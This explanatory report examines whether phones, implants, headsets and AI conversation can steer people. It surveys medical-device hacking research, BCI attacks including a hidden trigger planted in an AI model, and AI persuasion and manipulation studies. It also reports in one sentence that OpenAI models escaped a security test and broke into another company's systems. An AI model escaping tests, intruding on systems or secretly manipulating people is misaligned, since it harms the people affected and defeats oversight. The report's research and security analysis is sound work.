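We can estimate the effect by treating the membrane as a simple electrical circuit with a time constant τ, the time it takes to complete about 63% of its response to a steady push. For a field of frequency f, the response compared with that to a steady field of the same strength is:

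1 / √(1 + (2πfτ)²), or almost exactly 1 / (2πfτ) at high frequencies

Many Wi-Fi signals have a frequency of about 2.4 gigahertz, or 2.4 billion cycles per second. With a time constant of 10 milliseconds, 2πfτ is about 150 million, so the membrane's response is about 7 billionths of its response to a steady field.

European rules limit the power the head may absorb from a phone to 2 watts per kilogram of tissue. At this frequency, that corresponds to a field of roughly 30 volts per metre in the brain. Multiplying that field by 7 billionths gives the steady field that would have the same effect, about 0.2 millionths of a volt per metre. The weakest steady fields that measurably influence neurons in laboratory experiments are around a million times stronger, and magnetic stimulation uses stronger fields still. A router across the room produces a much weaker field than a phone against the ear.

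The calculation assumes that the membrane behaves like a passive circuit with a single time constant. The actual time constant depends on the shape of the cell and the direction of the field, and a small, round cell body can respond much faster than 10 milliseconds. Even with a time constant of a ten-millionth of a second, the response is only about 1/1,500 of the response to a steady field. A phone at the legal limit would then change the voltage across such a cell's membrane by less than a millionth of a volt, which is tens of thousands of times too little to make a resting neuron fire.

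Phones and routers also transmit in bursts, which repeat slowly enough for a neuron to follow. But the neuron could respond to them only if it converted the rapid oscillation inside each burst into a steady voltage, as the detector in a radio does. Researchers have looked for this conversion in cells and tissue at mobile-phone frequencies and found no sign of it.

Radio waves can also warm tissue without making neurons fire. A phone at the legal limit warms the brain by a fraction of a degree, which is less than body temperature normally varies over a day. The warmth spreads through the surrounding tissue, so it cannot send a signal to selected neurons. Very powerful microwave pulses, such as those from some radars, can heat tissue so suddenly that it expands and creates a pressure wave. People may hear this as a click or buzz, which reaches the brain through the ear. An ordinary phone is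 far too weak to cause this effect.

A phone can send commands to a brain stimulator designed to receive them. The stimulator's electrodes affect the brain, and the phone acts only as a remote control.

### What would change the picture

More electrodes would allow more detailed stimulation. *Advances in neuroprostheses* reports that monkeys with penetrating arrays of 1,024 electrodes judged the direction of artificial moving lights with 70% to 80% accuracy. Xing and colleagues note that two newer surface arrays with 1,024 channels have so far been placed in people only briefly, during operations. Neuralink hopes to stimulate the visual cortex with its Blindsight implant, but Radar Digital's *Neuralink presents Blindsight implant to restore vision* reported on 3 December 2026 that no one had yet received one.

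Implants with thousands of stimulating electrodes may therefore reach people within a few years, but they might improve vision less than one would expect from the number of electrodes. Fine and Boynton (2024), in *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects*, built a computer model that predicted what people saw in many earlier experiments. The model suggests that the organisation of the visual cortex itself will limit the quality of artificial vision for the foreseeable future.

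Stimulation matched to a person's own brain recordings is the closest of these advances, since patients already receive it in trials, though it would still require brain surgery. AI could speed up the search for signals and settings, which now takes a team of specialists days for each patient. If the depression trial succeeds, it will strengthen the evidence that software can reliably improve a mood with pulses the patient does not feel. That would be excellent news for people with severe depression, but controlling who can change the software would become more important.

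Precise stimulation without surgery is probably the furthest away, but it would matter most to the general public because it could be used on healthy people. Ultrasound is the leading candidate, and Merge Labs, an OpenAI-backed start-up, says it is exploring it, among other technologies. To affect someone precisely in daily life, a headset would have to do three things the 2025 helmet did not: aim through the skull without a scanner, stay on target as the wearer moved, and produce an effect strong enough to change behaviour.

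## Whether an outsider or an AI could take over devices in or on the body

Pacemakers, insulin pumps and brain stimulators all accept new settings from outside the body, because doctors and patients need to adjust them. Anyone who could send those settings without permission could use the device's existing functions to affect the body. Security researchers have taken over several kinds of device since 2008, usually from close by. As of late 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a malicious attack on an implant harming a patient.

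### From the internet to the implant

Most implants do not connect to the internet themselves. A heart implant typically sends readings by short-range radio to a bedside monitor or a phone app, which forwards them to the manufacturer's online service for the clinic to read. Clinic staff change the implant's settings with a separate computer called a programmer. An attacker on the internet would have to get through one of these systems to reach the patient.

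The online service has the usual website protections, such as passwords, and should also keep user accounts separate from anything that can alter treatment. Medtronic, a large maker of heart implants, has described flaws in its CareLink monitoring service that could have let an outsider find valid passwords and view users' information. The company says the flaws affected only the non-medical part of the service and could not have harmed patients directly, and that it has seen no attacks. Medtronic has an interest in saying so, but its claim about direct harm is plausible because the service mainly collects data from implants.

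A bedside monitor is a more useful target because it has an internet connection and a radio within range of a sleeping patient. Medtronic (2025) reported that an outside researcher had found flaws in its MyCareLink monitors. The FDA's *Cybersecurity* page lists a January 2017 warning about a more serious case, involving monitors and heart implants from St. Jude Medical. An attacker could have altered the monitor and used it to send commands to the implant, draining its battery or causing inappropriate shocks. The manufacturer repaired the monitors over their internet connection.

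Clinic programmers are harder to reach because they stay in the clinic, but they also need software updates. In 2018 researchers showed that attackers could interfere with the updates that Medtronic's programmers downloaded. The company then disabled online updates for those machines.

Phone apps are replacing patients' separate controllers. The phone's security and a process called pairing protect the link between the phone and the device. In pairing, the two agree on a secret so that they can recognise each other later. In *Brainjacking* (2016), Pycroft, Boccard and colleagues warned that if patients controlled implants from internet-connected phones, attackers could reach the implants through flaws in the phones. Since 2021 Abbott, which bought St. Jude, has offered American patients a service that lets a doctor adjust a brain stimulator remotely during a video call. The service deliberately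 creates a route from the internet to the brain, so these patients' safety depends on the software admitting only the doctor.

The last link is the radio signal between the device and nearby equipment. Its short range offers some protection, as do encryption, which scrambles the signal so that outsiders cannot read it, and authentication, which checks who sent it. Several of the devices that researchers have examined lacked encryption, authentication or both. In 2022 the FDA warned that a flaw in Medtronic's MiniMed 600 insulin pumps could let an attacker cause the pump to deliver too much or too little insulin, but only if the attacker was nearby while the owner was pairing the pump with another component.

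Even after all this, the implant may block a dangerous command. Most brain stimulators have limits that stop users from choosing settings that would damage tissue. But these limits are often part of the implant's built-in software, and Pycroft and colleagues point out that someone who replaced that software might be able to remove them.

Stronger security can also make a device worse for the patient. Encryption uses power, and many implants need surgery when the battery runs out. An implant that accepted commands only from the patient's own clinic could be deadly if the patient arrived unconscious at another hospital. Designers therefore have to leave some form of emergency access, which an attacker might also use.

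### What researchers have taken over

| When | Device | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Implanted heart defibrillator | 10 centimetres | Kohno's group could disable it or make it trigger a potentially fatal rhythm |
| 2011 | Insulin pump | Not reported | Jay Radcliffe got past the pump's security and outlined a potentially lethal attack |
| By 2012 | Insulin pump | 90 metres | Barnaby Jack took control without knowing the pump's serial number |
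| 2018 | Brain stimulator | Not reported | A team in Belgium found that its radio signals were unprotected |
| 2026 | Pacemaker | Close proximity | Marie Moe's team found no check on who was changing its settings or software |

None of these was an attack on a patient. Radcliffe is a security researcher who has diabetes, and Pycroft and colleagues say he used cheap equipment and public information about the device. His method required the pump's serial number. Jack removed that requirement and later showed that he could also take control of an implanted defibrillator. Jack's pump demonstration had a range of 90 metres, enough to reach someone in another building, so short range cannot protect every device. The table gives the distances researchers reported, and a better antenna might extend some of them.

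The Register's *Surprise! Wireless brain implants are insecure* (2018) describes the stimulator study. The Belgian team used off-the-shelf equipment and the implant's official programmer to work out how the implant communicated. They argued that an attacker without a programmer could do the same more slowly. An attack could have disabled or killed a patient.

According to the headline, attackers could also "steal thoughts", but this was a worry about future implants that might transmit brain signals. The team's tests gave no evidence that it was possible with the device they studied. As a defence, the team proposed using random numbers drawn from the patient's own brain activity to make an encryption key. The implant would send the key through the body to a device touching the skin, so that someone across the room could not pick it up.

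*Hacking a Biotronik cardiac pacemaker* (Laskov, 2026) reports the newest demonstration. Moe, a Norwegian professor who depends on a pacemaker, and two colleagues analysed Biotronik's Evia DR-T pacemaker and the module that clinics use to program it. The pacemaker accepted new settings and even new built-in software without checking that the sender had permission. The Evia is more than a decade old, and newer models may be safer. But a pacemaker can stay in someone's chest for about that long, so such problems can last for years.

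### Attacks with and without knowledge of the patient

Pycroft and colleagues distinguish between blind attacks on brain implants, made without any knowledge of the patient, and targeted ones. A blind attacker could switch off the stimulator, which in some illnesses makes symptoms return suddenly and severely, or wear out the battery so that the patient needs another operation. They could also steal the patient's name and diagnosis from the device. If they got past the safety limits, they could damage brain tissue and leave the patient seriously disabled.

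A targeted attacker who knew something about the patient's illness and where the electrodes are could try to worsen the patient's movement, cause pain, weaken impulse control or disturb the patient's mood. Without medical records, the attacker would have to experiment on the patient, who might well notice something was wrong and go to the clinic.

Perhaps the most concerning attack, according to Pycroft and colleagues, would use an electrode in a part of the brain involved in reward. The attacker would stimulate it whenever the victim did something the attacker wanted, which might make the victim do it more often. The victim might never suspect the implant.

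Steering someone this way would also be very hard. The attacker would need long-term control of the implant and a way of watching the victim, and in 2016 few patients had electrodes in the right place. Pycroft and colleagues cite evidence that stimulation there can strengthen or weaken the effect of rewards, but they do not describe anyone being steered this way. The attacker could also reward an act only after the victim had done it, so this is a poor method for making someone do a complicated thing once, such as signing over a house.

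Pycroft and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had attempted any of the attacks they described, and they judged the risk to be low. They thought the main difficulty was getting access to the device, and that someone with access could easily find out what to do with it. Their judgment of the risk therefore depends on how connected the devices are. Since then, phone apps and remote programming have made access easier for doctors, and possibly for attackers.

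### Hijacking a headset

*NERVE Attacks* (2026), a study by Zahra Tarkhani, Anil Madhavapeddy and colleagues, deals with devices that read the brain. It concerns headsets that record brain waves through the scalp, and the AI models that turn those recordings into commands. The team divides the possible attacks into five classes:

- forging a brain signal that the software accepts as the user's;
- shifting a signal slightly in time, so that the software fails to recognise it;
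- recording a real signal and replaying it later to repeat the command;
- exploiting unprotected radio links and ordinary software flaws;
- planting a hidden trigger in the AI model, which then behaves normally until something like an eye blink sets it off.

The team used a testing system called EEGle to find 17 new attacks specific to brain signals. They tried some of these on a game from the 2024 Cybathlon, a competition for people who use assistive technology. Players use a BCI to move a cursor, steer a wheelchair and operate an ice machine with a robotic arm. The researchers took over all three tasks in about eight seconds, according to Madhavapeddy's *Hitting a NERVE with attacks on AI-powered brain-computer interfaces* (2026). In the ice machine task, one misreading of the user's signal made the arm tip over.

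These attacks changed the commands that came out of the headset's software. They wrote nothing to the player's brain and left the player's thoughts and intentions unchanged. A player would see the cursor going the wrong way and could take the headset off.

Hijacked commands could still be dangerous outside a game. A paralysed person in a real wheelchair might be unable to stop it, and people watching would assume the user was steering. If someone forged the signals going into a speech decoder, listeners might believe the user had chosen the words. The victim would know the truth but might have no other way to tell anyone.

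Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma (2023) had already shown in *Brain-Hack* that an attacker can reach the headset by radio. They injected false brain waves into a recording device and used them to control a BCI. They also warned that false signals could lead to a serious misdiagnosis if doctors were using the recording to examine a patient.

Reading from the brain and writing to it are harder to separate in a closed-loop device such as an adaptive DBS implant, which adjusts its stimulation according to the brain activity it measures. An attacker who could falsify those measurements could change the stimulation without sending the device a command. Pycroft and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges by interfering with the system that controlled them. But they also think adaptive stimulators might be safer in one way, because people would need to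 adjust them less often and manufacturers could therefore make the controls harder to reach. The headset attacks are only weak evidence about such implants, which record from inside the brain and usually keep their output within limits set by a doctor.

### What has gone wrong so far

The FDA lists 18 security alerts and updates between June 2013 and January 2025, covering pacemakers, insulin pumps, hospital drug pumps, patient monitors and software that many devices share. The agency says it knows of no injuries or deaths from security incidents in any of these cases, and of no deliberate attack on a particular device in use.

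The absence of known attacks is reassuring but not conclusive. The FDA's statement applies only to the cases on its list. Devices also fail fairly often without being attacked, and Pycroft and colleagues note that doctors rarely investigate a failed implant in a way that would reveal tampering. A single hidden attack could therefore go unrecorded. Many attacks on pacemakers would be much harder to miss, because patients at different clinics would fall ill from the same device fault.

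Faulty software, by contrast, has clearly injured people. In 2024 the manufacturer Tandem recalled a version of an iPhone app that worked with its insulin pump. The app kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down. By mid-April the company had received 224 reports of injuries, and the recall covered about 86,000 copies of the app in the United States. The pump warned users that its battery was low, but a mistake in a phone app still stopped medical devices in many homes at once.

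Fixing a security flaw can carry risks too. The 2017 pacemaker update mentioned earlier covered about 465,000 devices in the United States. Based on earlier updates, the manufacturer estimated a 0.003% chance that an update would make a pacemaker stop working completely. At that rate, updating every device would disable about 14 of them. That risk would be worth taking if attacks were likely, but nobody knew of any at the time.

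The pacemaker's flaws became public after a security firm, MedSec, gave its findings in 2016 to an investor who was betting that St. Jude's share price would fall. Both stood to gain from alarming people, which was a good reason to check their claims carefully. Other researchers disputed some of the evidence, but the FDA confirmed that there were real flaws.

Some of the most extensive unofficial control of medical devices has come from patients. People with diabetes exploited weak security in old Medtronic pumps to connect the pumps to their own software, which adjusted their insulin automatically before companies sold anything similar. This showed that outside software could run an insulin pump day after day, but the patients had physical access to their pumps and wanted them to work. In 2019, about eight years after Radcliffe's demonstration, the FDA recommended that patients replace pumps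 from the same family.

People who want to harm someone often have simpler methods than taking over a device. Pycroft and colleagues cite a murder in which the killer misused an insulin pump without hacking it. In 2008, attackers filled an epilepsy website with flashing images meant to cause seizures, apparently for fun. In 2024, criminals locked the computers of a London hospital trust's blood-testing provider. The trust confirmed in 2025 that the attack had contributed to the death of a patient, who had faced a long wait for a test result.

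Medical technology companies are already frequent victims of cyberattacks. posttoday (2026), a Thai news site, counted at least ten victims by September 2026. The attacks caused computer failures and leaked patients' data, and some affected treatment. Medtronic also disclosed unauthorised access to its systems. Breaking into a manufacturer's systems does not give an intruder control of its implants, but it could bring them closer to the trusted services that its devices use.

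### What AI changes

Finding a serious software flaw used to take a skilled person a lot of time. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to the model Claude Mythos Preview, so they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. By October the project had helped find more than 100,000 flaws of all kinds, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026).

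Most of these findings are probably real. Mythos Preview also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Experts checked 1,752 of the flaws it had rated as serious and found that 91% were genuine and 62% were serious.

An attack from the internet on an implant would probably need several flaws in a row, so the ability to link flaws together is at least as important as the ability to find them. The UK's AI Security Institute tests this with two simulated attacks on computer networks, and Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both. One has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, according to TechTarget. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that the length of the security tasks models can complete alone has been doubling every few months. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that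 its models had escaped from a security test and broken into another company's systems.

In May 2026 Google revealed that criminal hackers had used an AI model to find a new flaw and turn it into a working attack, according to Medcrypt's *What an AI-Discovered Zero-Day Means for Medical Device Security* (2026). The flaw was in a tool for managing computer systems, not in a medical device. Medcrypt sells security products to device manufacturers, so it has an interest in alarming them.

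None of these reports names an implant, insulin pump or pacemaker among the targets. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that healthcare organisations joined the project in June, but does not specify whether any of them make devices. The nearest published example is a flaw in hospital software used around the world, which exposed sensitive data. Google's Gemini 4 Argon discovered it, according to Bruce (2026) in *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software*. The NERVE team, however, used AI against brain-reading headsets. Madhavapeddy says that language models could readily supply the details needed to forge a brain signal, so an attacker no longer needs to understand neuroscience.

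The evidence that AI could help someone break into an implant is therefore indirect, but I would be surprised if medical devices were an exception.

Devices in or on the body run the same kinds of code as other software, and sometimes use the same components. One of the flaws Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use to check whom they are communicating with. The library's developers have since fixed the flaw.

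AI cannot supply everything an attacker needs. Researchers who study an implant usually have to obtain one, along with the equipment that communicates with it. The Belgian team, for example, relied on having the implant's programming device. A model can analyse the software once somebody has extracted it, and it can attack an online service by itself. To reach an implant by radio, it would need a human helper or a device already near the patient, such as a hacked phone.

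Defenders can use the same models, and manufacturers see their own code before anyone else does, but they can be slow to fix flaws. By late May, developers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported, although many of the reports were recent. Fixes for medical devices usually take longer, because manufacturers must test each change for safety and some patients must visit a clinic to receive it.

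In May, Health-ISAC, which shares security warnings among healthcare companies, predicted in *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications* (2026) that unregulated models able to find software flaws would be widely available by mid-to-late 2026. That forecast looks reasonable so far. In August, Madhavapeddy described using a model on a desktop computer to search code for flaws, where no AI company could monitor or refuse the work.

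### Could one attack reach many patients?

Radio range is the most obvious obstacle to a mass attack. An attacker who had to stand near each victim and could reach five a day would need 200 days to attack 1,000 people, with a growing chance of being caught. But range is no longer an obstacle if the attacker can use the phones and bedside monitors that patients already keep nearby. The faulty insulin pump app affected people all over the United States without anyone going near them.

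Differences between devices also make attacks harder to spread. An attack that works on one company's pacemaker will usually fail on another's, and may fail on an older model from the same company. Shared components weaken this protection. The FDA has issued alerts about flaws in Log4j, a widely used logging program, and in Axeda, software that lets staff operate equipment remotely and was built into numerous devices from several manufacturers. AI could weaken the protection further by adapting an attack to each device model, which would once have taken a team of specialists.

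Offline operation is a stronger defence. A pacemaker keeps pacing when its monitor is unplugged, and an attacker cannot send commands over the internet to a device that accepts new settings only from a programming device in the clinic. Limits built into the hardware can be stronger still, because no software update can remove them. For example, an insulin pump cannot deliver more insulin than its reservoir holds, but this limit alone does not make the pump safe, because a full reservoir usually contains several days' supply.

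In a mass attack, the attacker would also know little about how each patient would respond. The same command sent to 10,000 brain stimulators would have different effects because the patients' electrodes and illnesses differ. Switching all the devices off would be far easier than making their owners feel or want the same thing, but thousands of patients would notice the shutdown within hours or days. To influence them secretly, the attacker would have to learn how each person responded and adjust each stimulator separately. AI could do much of that work, but only with continuous access to the implants and reliable information about what the patients were feeling or doing.

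An attack on one chosen person avoids most of these difficulties. Doctors reportedly disabled the wireless function of US Vice President Dick Cheney's defibrillator while he was in office because they feared someone might use it to assassinate him. A patient with no powerful enemies has much less reason to give up remote monitoring, which can alert doctors to a failing device or a dangerous heart rhythm.

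## How far screens, sounds and conversation can steer people

Everything people see and hear changes activity in their brains, so a phone can affect its owner's brain without an implant. Flashing images on a screen can cause seizures in a few people. In recent experiments with tens of thousands of people, conversations with AI models changed opinions, usually by a modest amount.

### Flashing images and sounds

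On 16 December 1997, a Pokémon cartoon on Japanese television showed an explosion using red and blue flashes that alternated about 12 times a second for several seconds. Ambulances took 685 viewers to hospital, most of them children. According to a 2005 review for the Epilepsy Foundation of America, only 24% of those who had a seizure during the cartoon had previously had a spontaneous seizure.

Flashing light makes large groups of neurons in the visual cortex fire at the same time. In people with photosensitive epilepsy, this firing can spread and become a seizure. Roughly one person in 4,000 has the condition, and some do not know it. The risk is highest at around 15 to 25 flashes a second, and it rises when the flashes are brighter or fill more of the person's view. Guidelines for broadcasters and websites therefore advise against more than three flashes in any second.

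In December 2016 an attacker used this effect against Kurt Eichenwald, an American journalist who had written about his epilepsy. Eichenwald opened a message on Twitter, saw a flashing image with the words "You deserve a seizure for your posts", and had a seizure. A Texas grand jury later indicted a man for assault with a deadly weapon, and the indictment listed the image as part of the weapon.

The attacker used an ordinary screen to produce a chosen effect on Eichenwald's body, but the attack was not hidden. Flashing images also give an attacker only one possible effect. An AI agent could send them to many people, but so could much simpler software, and some phones and tablets can now dim flashing video automatically.

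Sound offers even less control. Music can trigger seizures, but extremely rarely. Sellers of "binaural beats" claim that if a slightly different tone is played in each ear, the brain's rhythms will follow the difference between their frequencies. A 2023 review of 14 studies found five that supported this idea, eight that contradicted it and one with mixed results. Even if the tones did change a brain rhythm, they would not carry a message.

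### Images, sentences and games designed with AI

Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo showed in 2019 that a picture can be designed to activate chosen neurons in a monkey's brain. They recorded from electrodes in V4, an area that responds to shapes and textures, and used an artificial neural network to predict how the neurons there would respond to any image. A computer then adjusted an image, step by step, until the network predicted the strongest possible response at one chosen site. When the monkeys looked at the finished images, the chosen sites were about 40% more active than for natural images. The researchers also tried, with less success, to activate one site while keeping activity at neighbouring sites low.

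Greta Tuckute and colleagues did something similar with language in 2024. They scanned five people reading 1,000 sentences and used a language model to predict how strongly each sentence would activate the brain's language areas. They then searched a huge collection of text for sentences that should produce unusually high or low activity, and the predictions held up in new participants. Sentences with odd grammar or surprising meanings raised activity, while plain ones, such as "We were sitting on the couch", lowered it. High activity probably means the reader is working hard to understand the sentence, which does not make the sentence more convincing.

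Neither team tried to change what people did. Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan tried this in a 2020 study of simple games. In one game, people chose 100 times between two options that sometimes gave a reward. An algorithm had to steer them towards one option, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each option, so it could not simply reward the target more often. It had learned from earlier players' records how people react to wins and losses, so it could place the target's rewards in rounds when players were likely to choose the target, and the other option's rewards in rounds when they were unlikely to choose that option. People picked the target about 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

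The algorithm did steer players' choices, and they had no easy way to notice it. But players had no reason to prefer either option, and the algorithm controlled everything they learned about them. Someone deciding whether to sell a house has strong reasons of their own and many other sources of information.

Other researchers have built on these three studies, which are now several years old. In 2025, Ohad Dan, Ori Plonsky and Yonatan Loewenstein reported on a contest to bias people's choices in a similar game. Rewards planned with a mathematical model of choice biased choices more effectively than those planned from general psychological principles. In another 2025 study, Morgan Talbot and colleagues used a vision model to exaggerate the features that distinguish similar pictures, such as images of different skin conditions. People who trained on the altered pictures later classified ordinary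 ones more accurately, so these methods can also help the people who see the images.

### Messages too brief to notice

A subliminal message is one that people see or hear without being aware of it. The idea became famous in 1957, when the market researcher James Vicary claimed to have raised sales at a New Jersey cinema by flashing "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" during films. He later admitted that his data were too limited to be meaningful.

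Careful experiments have found small effects. In 2006, Johan Karremans and colleagues in the Netherlands flashed an iced tea brand's name for 23 thousandths of a second at a time. This made people who were already thirsty more likely to choose that brand over another drink, but it had little effect on people who were not thirsty. Both options were drinks a thirsty person might want anyway.

Stronger claims have done badly in tests. In 1991 Anthony Greenwald and colleagues tested audio tapes that supposedly contained hidden messages to improve memory or self-esteem, and secretly swapped the labels on some of them. Neither kind of tape worked as advertised. But people who thought they had used a memory tape tended to believe their memory had improved, whichever tape they had heard.

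A hidden word can at best remind someone of something they already know. Unlike a chatbot, it cannot give them reasons to change their mind.

### How far a conversation moves opinions

Most experiments on AI persuasion follow a similar plan. Participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chat with a language model told to argue for one side, and then rate the statement again. A control group has no chat, or chats about something unrelated. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points.

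*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these projects, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The chats lasted nine minutes on average and had an average persuasive effect of 9.4 points. The researchers estimate that a model with every persuasive advantage they tested would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

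Voters are harder to move when they already know the candidates well. In a companion study, David Rand and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and had each chat with a model that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris, and likely Harris voters moved 2.3 points towards Trump, Science in Poland reports.

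The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where opposition supporters shifted by up to 10 points and roughly one person in ten changed how they said they would vote, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). The biggest shift, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, was among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Most of them had probably thought much less about the measure than about Trump.

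*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with the videos that campaigns already use to change opinions. It tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. When the question was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge local students, chatbots raised the share of people in favour by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, chatbots raised opposition by about 14 points, compared with about 6 for a video advertisement. The second comparison is weaker because the video failed to play and the researchers had to estimate its effect from an earlier study.

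Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive in both experiments, and xAI's Grok 4 was the least. These figures are shares of people who support a policy, so they can't be compared with the average shifts on a 0 to 100 scale. A chat also takes longer than a 30-to-60-second video, which may explain part of its advantage.

Chatbots also out-persuade skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. Many debaters returned after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place, but it still beat them by about 4 points.

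The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, at about 50 words every minute and a half. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply and began almost instantly. Its advantage therefore seems to come more from how much it can say than from insight into the listener. An assistant speaking in someone's ear would lose part of that advantage, because 294 words take about two minutes to speak.

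### Facts, and things that look like facts

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Models told to provide facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some well-known techniques, including appeals to the listener's moral values, did worse than that basic instruction.

Extra training helped as well. The researchers built a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, they used it to choose from at least 12 replies the one it rated most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the effect of freely available models. It made one model small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would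 add only about 1.6 points.

Giving models a person's opinions, and in some cases their age, gender and politics, made them more persuasive by less than half a point on average, a surprisingly small gain. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

These results partly test Rosenberg's control loop, in which a wearable assistant adjusts its tactics to the wearer's reactions. Choosing each reply for its predicted effect worked, but the gains were modest. The models could read only what people typed, so nobody yet knows how much seeing a face or measuring a pulse would help an assistant.

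Greater persuasion also tended to come with lower accuracy. In fact-checks, 81% of the claims in the 2025 experiments were rated accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Under the most persuasive combination of conditions, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate. Rand told Scientific American that a model which runs out of good evidence "has to start grasping at straws".

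People were responding to the amount of apparent evidence, and few of them could check 25 claims in nine minutes. The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded them. When the researchers told one model to make up evidence, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive.

Telling a model to use facts does not always make it more persuasive. When Chen and colleagues gave several models this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 became somewhat more persuasive, but the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from about 20 points to 11. Evidence did matter in *Just the Facts* (2026), which tested conversations meant to weaken belief in conspiracy theories. An AI that only provided facts and counterarguments lowered belief by about 12 points, and an AI that had to avoid evidence did much worse.

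Some participants in that study learned in advance that the AI would try to persuade them, but the warning made no detectable difference. An AI may therefore have little need to hide that it is trying to persuade someone. Hiding a political bias may be more useful, because *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people are harder to persuade when they think a model is biased.

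### Does manipulation work better?

Persuasion with true facts can respect a person's judgment, but manipulation deceives people or exploits their weaknesses. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine Google DeepMind studies of manipulation, which used the company's Gemini 3 Pro model and involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

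Participants considered a public policy, two fictitious investment funds or two fictitious health supplements. One group read cards that favoured one side. The others chatted with the model, which secretly aimed to persuade them to take one side. For some of these participants, the model also had instructions to use manipulative tactics such as fear, guilt and false urgency.

The table compares people who read cards with people who chatted to the model that had these instructions. The "switched sides" columns include only people who began on the other side.

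| Topic | Switched sides: cards | Switched sides: chatbot | Spent or risked a bonus: cards | Spent or risked a bonus: chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 49% | 12% | 15% |
| Investments | 35% | 65% | 52% | 62% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 55% | 10% | 11% |

The chatbot changed many more minds about investments than the cards did. It clearly affected what people did with their money only in the investment studies, where about a dollar was at stake. People could invest that dollar in whichever strategy they had settled on, so some who took the risk were following their own plan rather than the chatbot's. The cards about supplements were unusually persuasive, which may be one reason the chatbot added so little there.

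The model used manipulative tactics in 30% of its replies on public policy when told to manipulate, compared with 9% when it only had a secret goal. Yet the two versions were about equally successful on that topic. Opinions tended to change less when the model appealed to fear and guilt, and more when it blamed other groups. These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the difference, because the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting it.

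Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so results from one country are a poor guide to those in another. King (2026), writing for Google DeepMind in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The company nevertheless uses such tests to judge whether its models are approaching a manipulation threshold in its safety framework.

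### Getting people to act

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked people to sign real petitions on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, because just agreeing with a statement takes no effort. The two experiments included 14,779 British adults in total. To sign, participants had to visit a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the campaign.

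A chat of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, people also gave the campaign an average of 8 pence more from a bonus payment.

Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, the chats' effect on opinions had almost no correlation with their effect on signatures (0.05). Facts were among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. The best strategy for this combined all the others, but raised signing by only 7.5 points more than facts did.

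One reason is that opinions changed most among people who did not support the petition, whereas signatures came mainly from people who already did. The AI was often getting supporters to do something they agreed with but might not have got round to. This influence is important, since campaigns work hard to get supporters to act, but it is very different from making people act against their wishes.

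AI can also persuade people to give money. Hackenburg and colleagues found that in typed conversations, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at winning real-money donations to Save the Children. Typing may have put the canvassers at a disadvantage.

Signing a petition or giving away part of a small bonus is easy, and none of these experiments shows that a chatbot could make people give up their savings, leave a partner or commit a crime. Con artists persuade some victims to hand over their savings, usually after weeks of contact, but researchers could not ethically test whether an AI can do the same.

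### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

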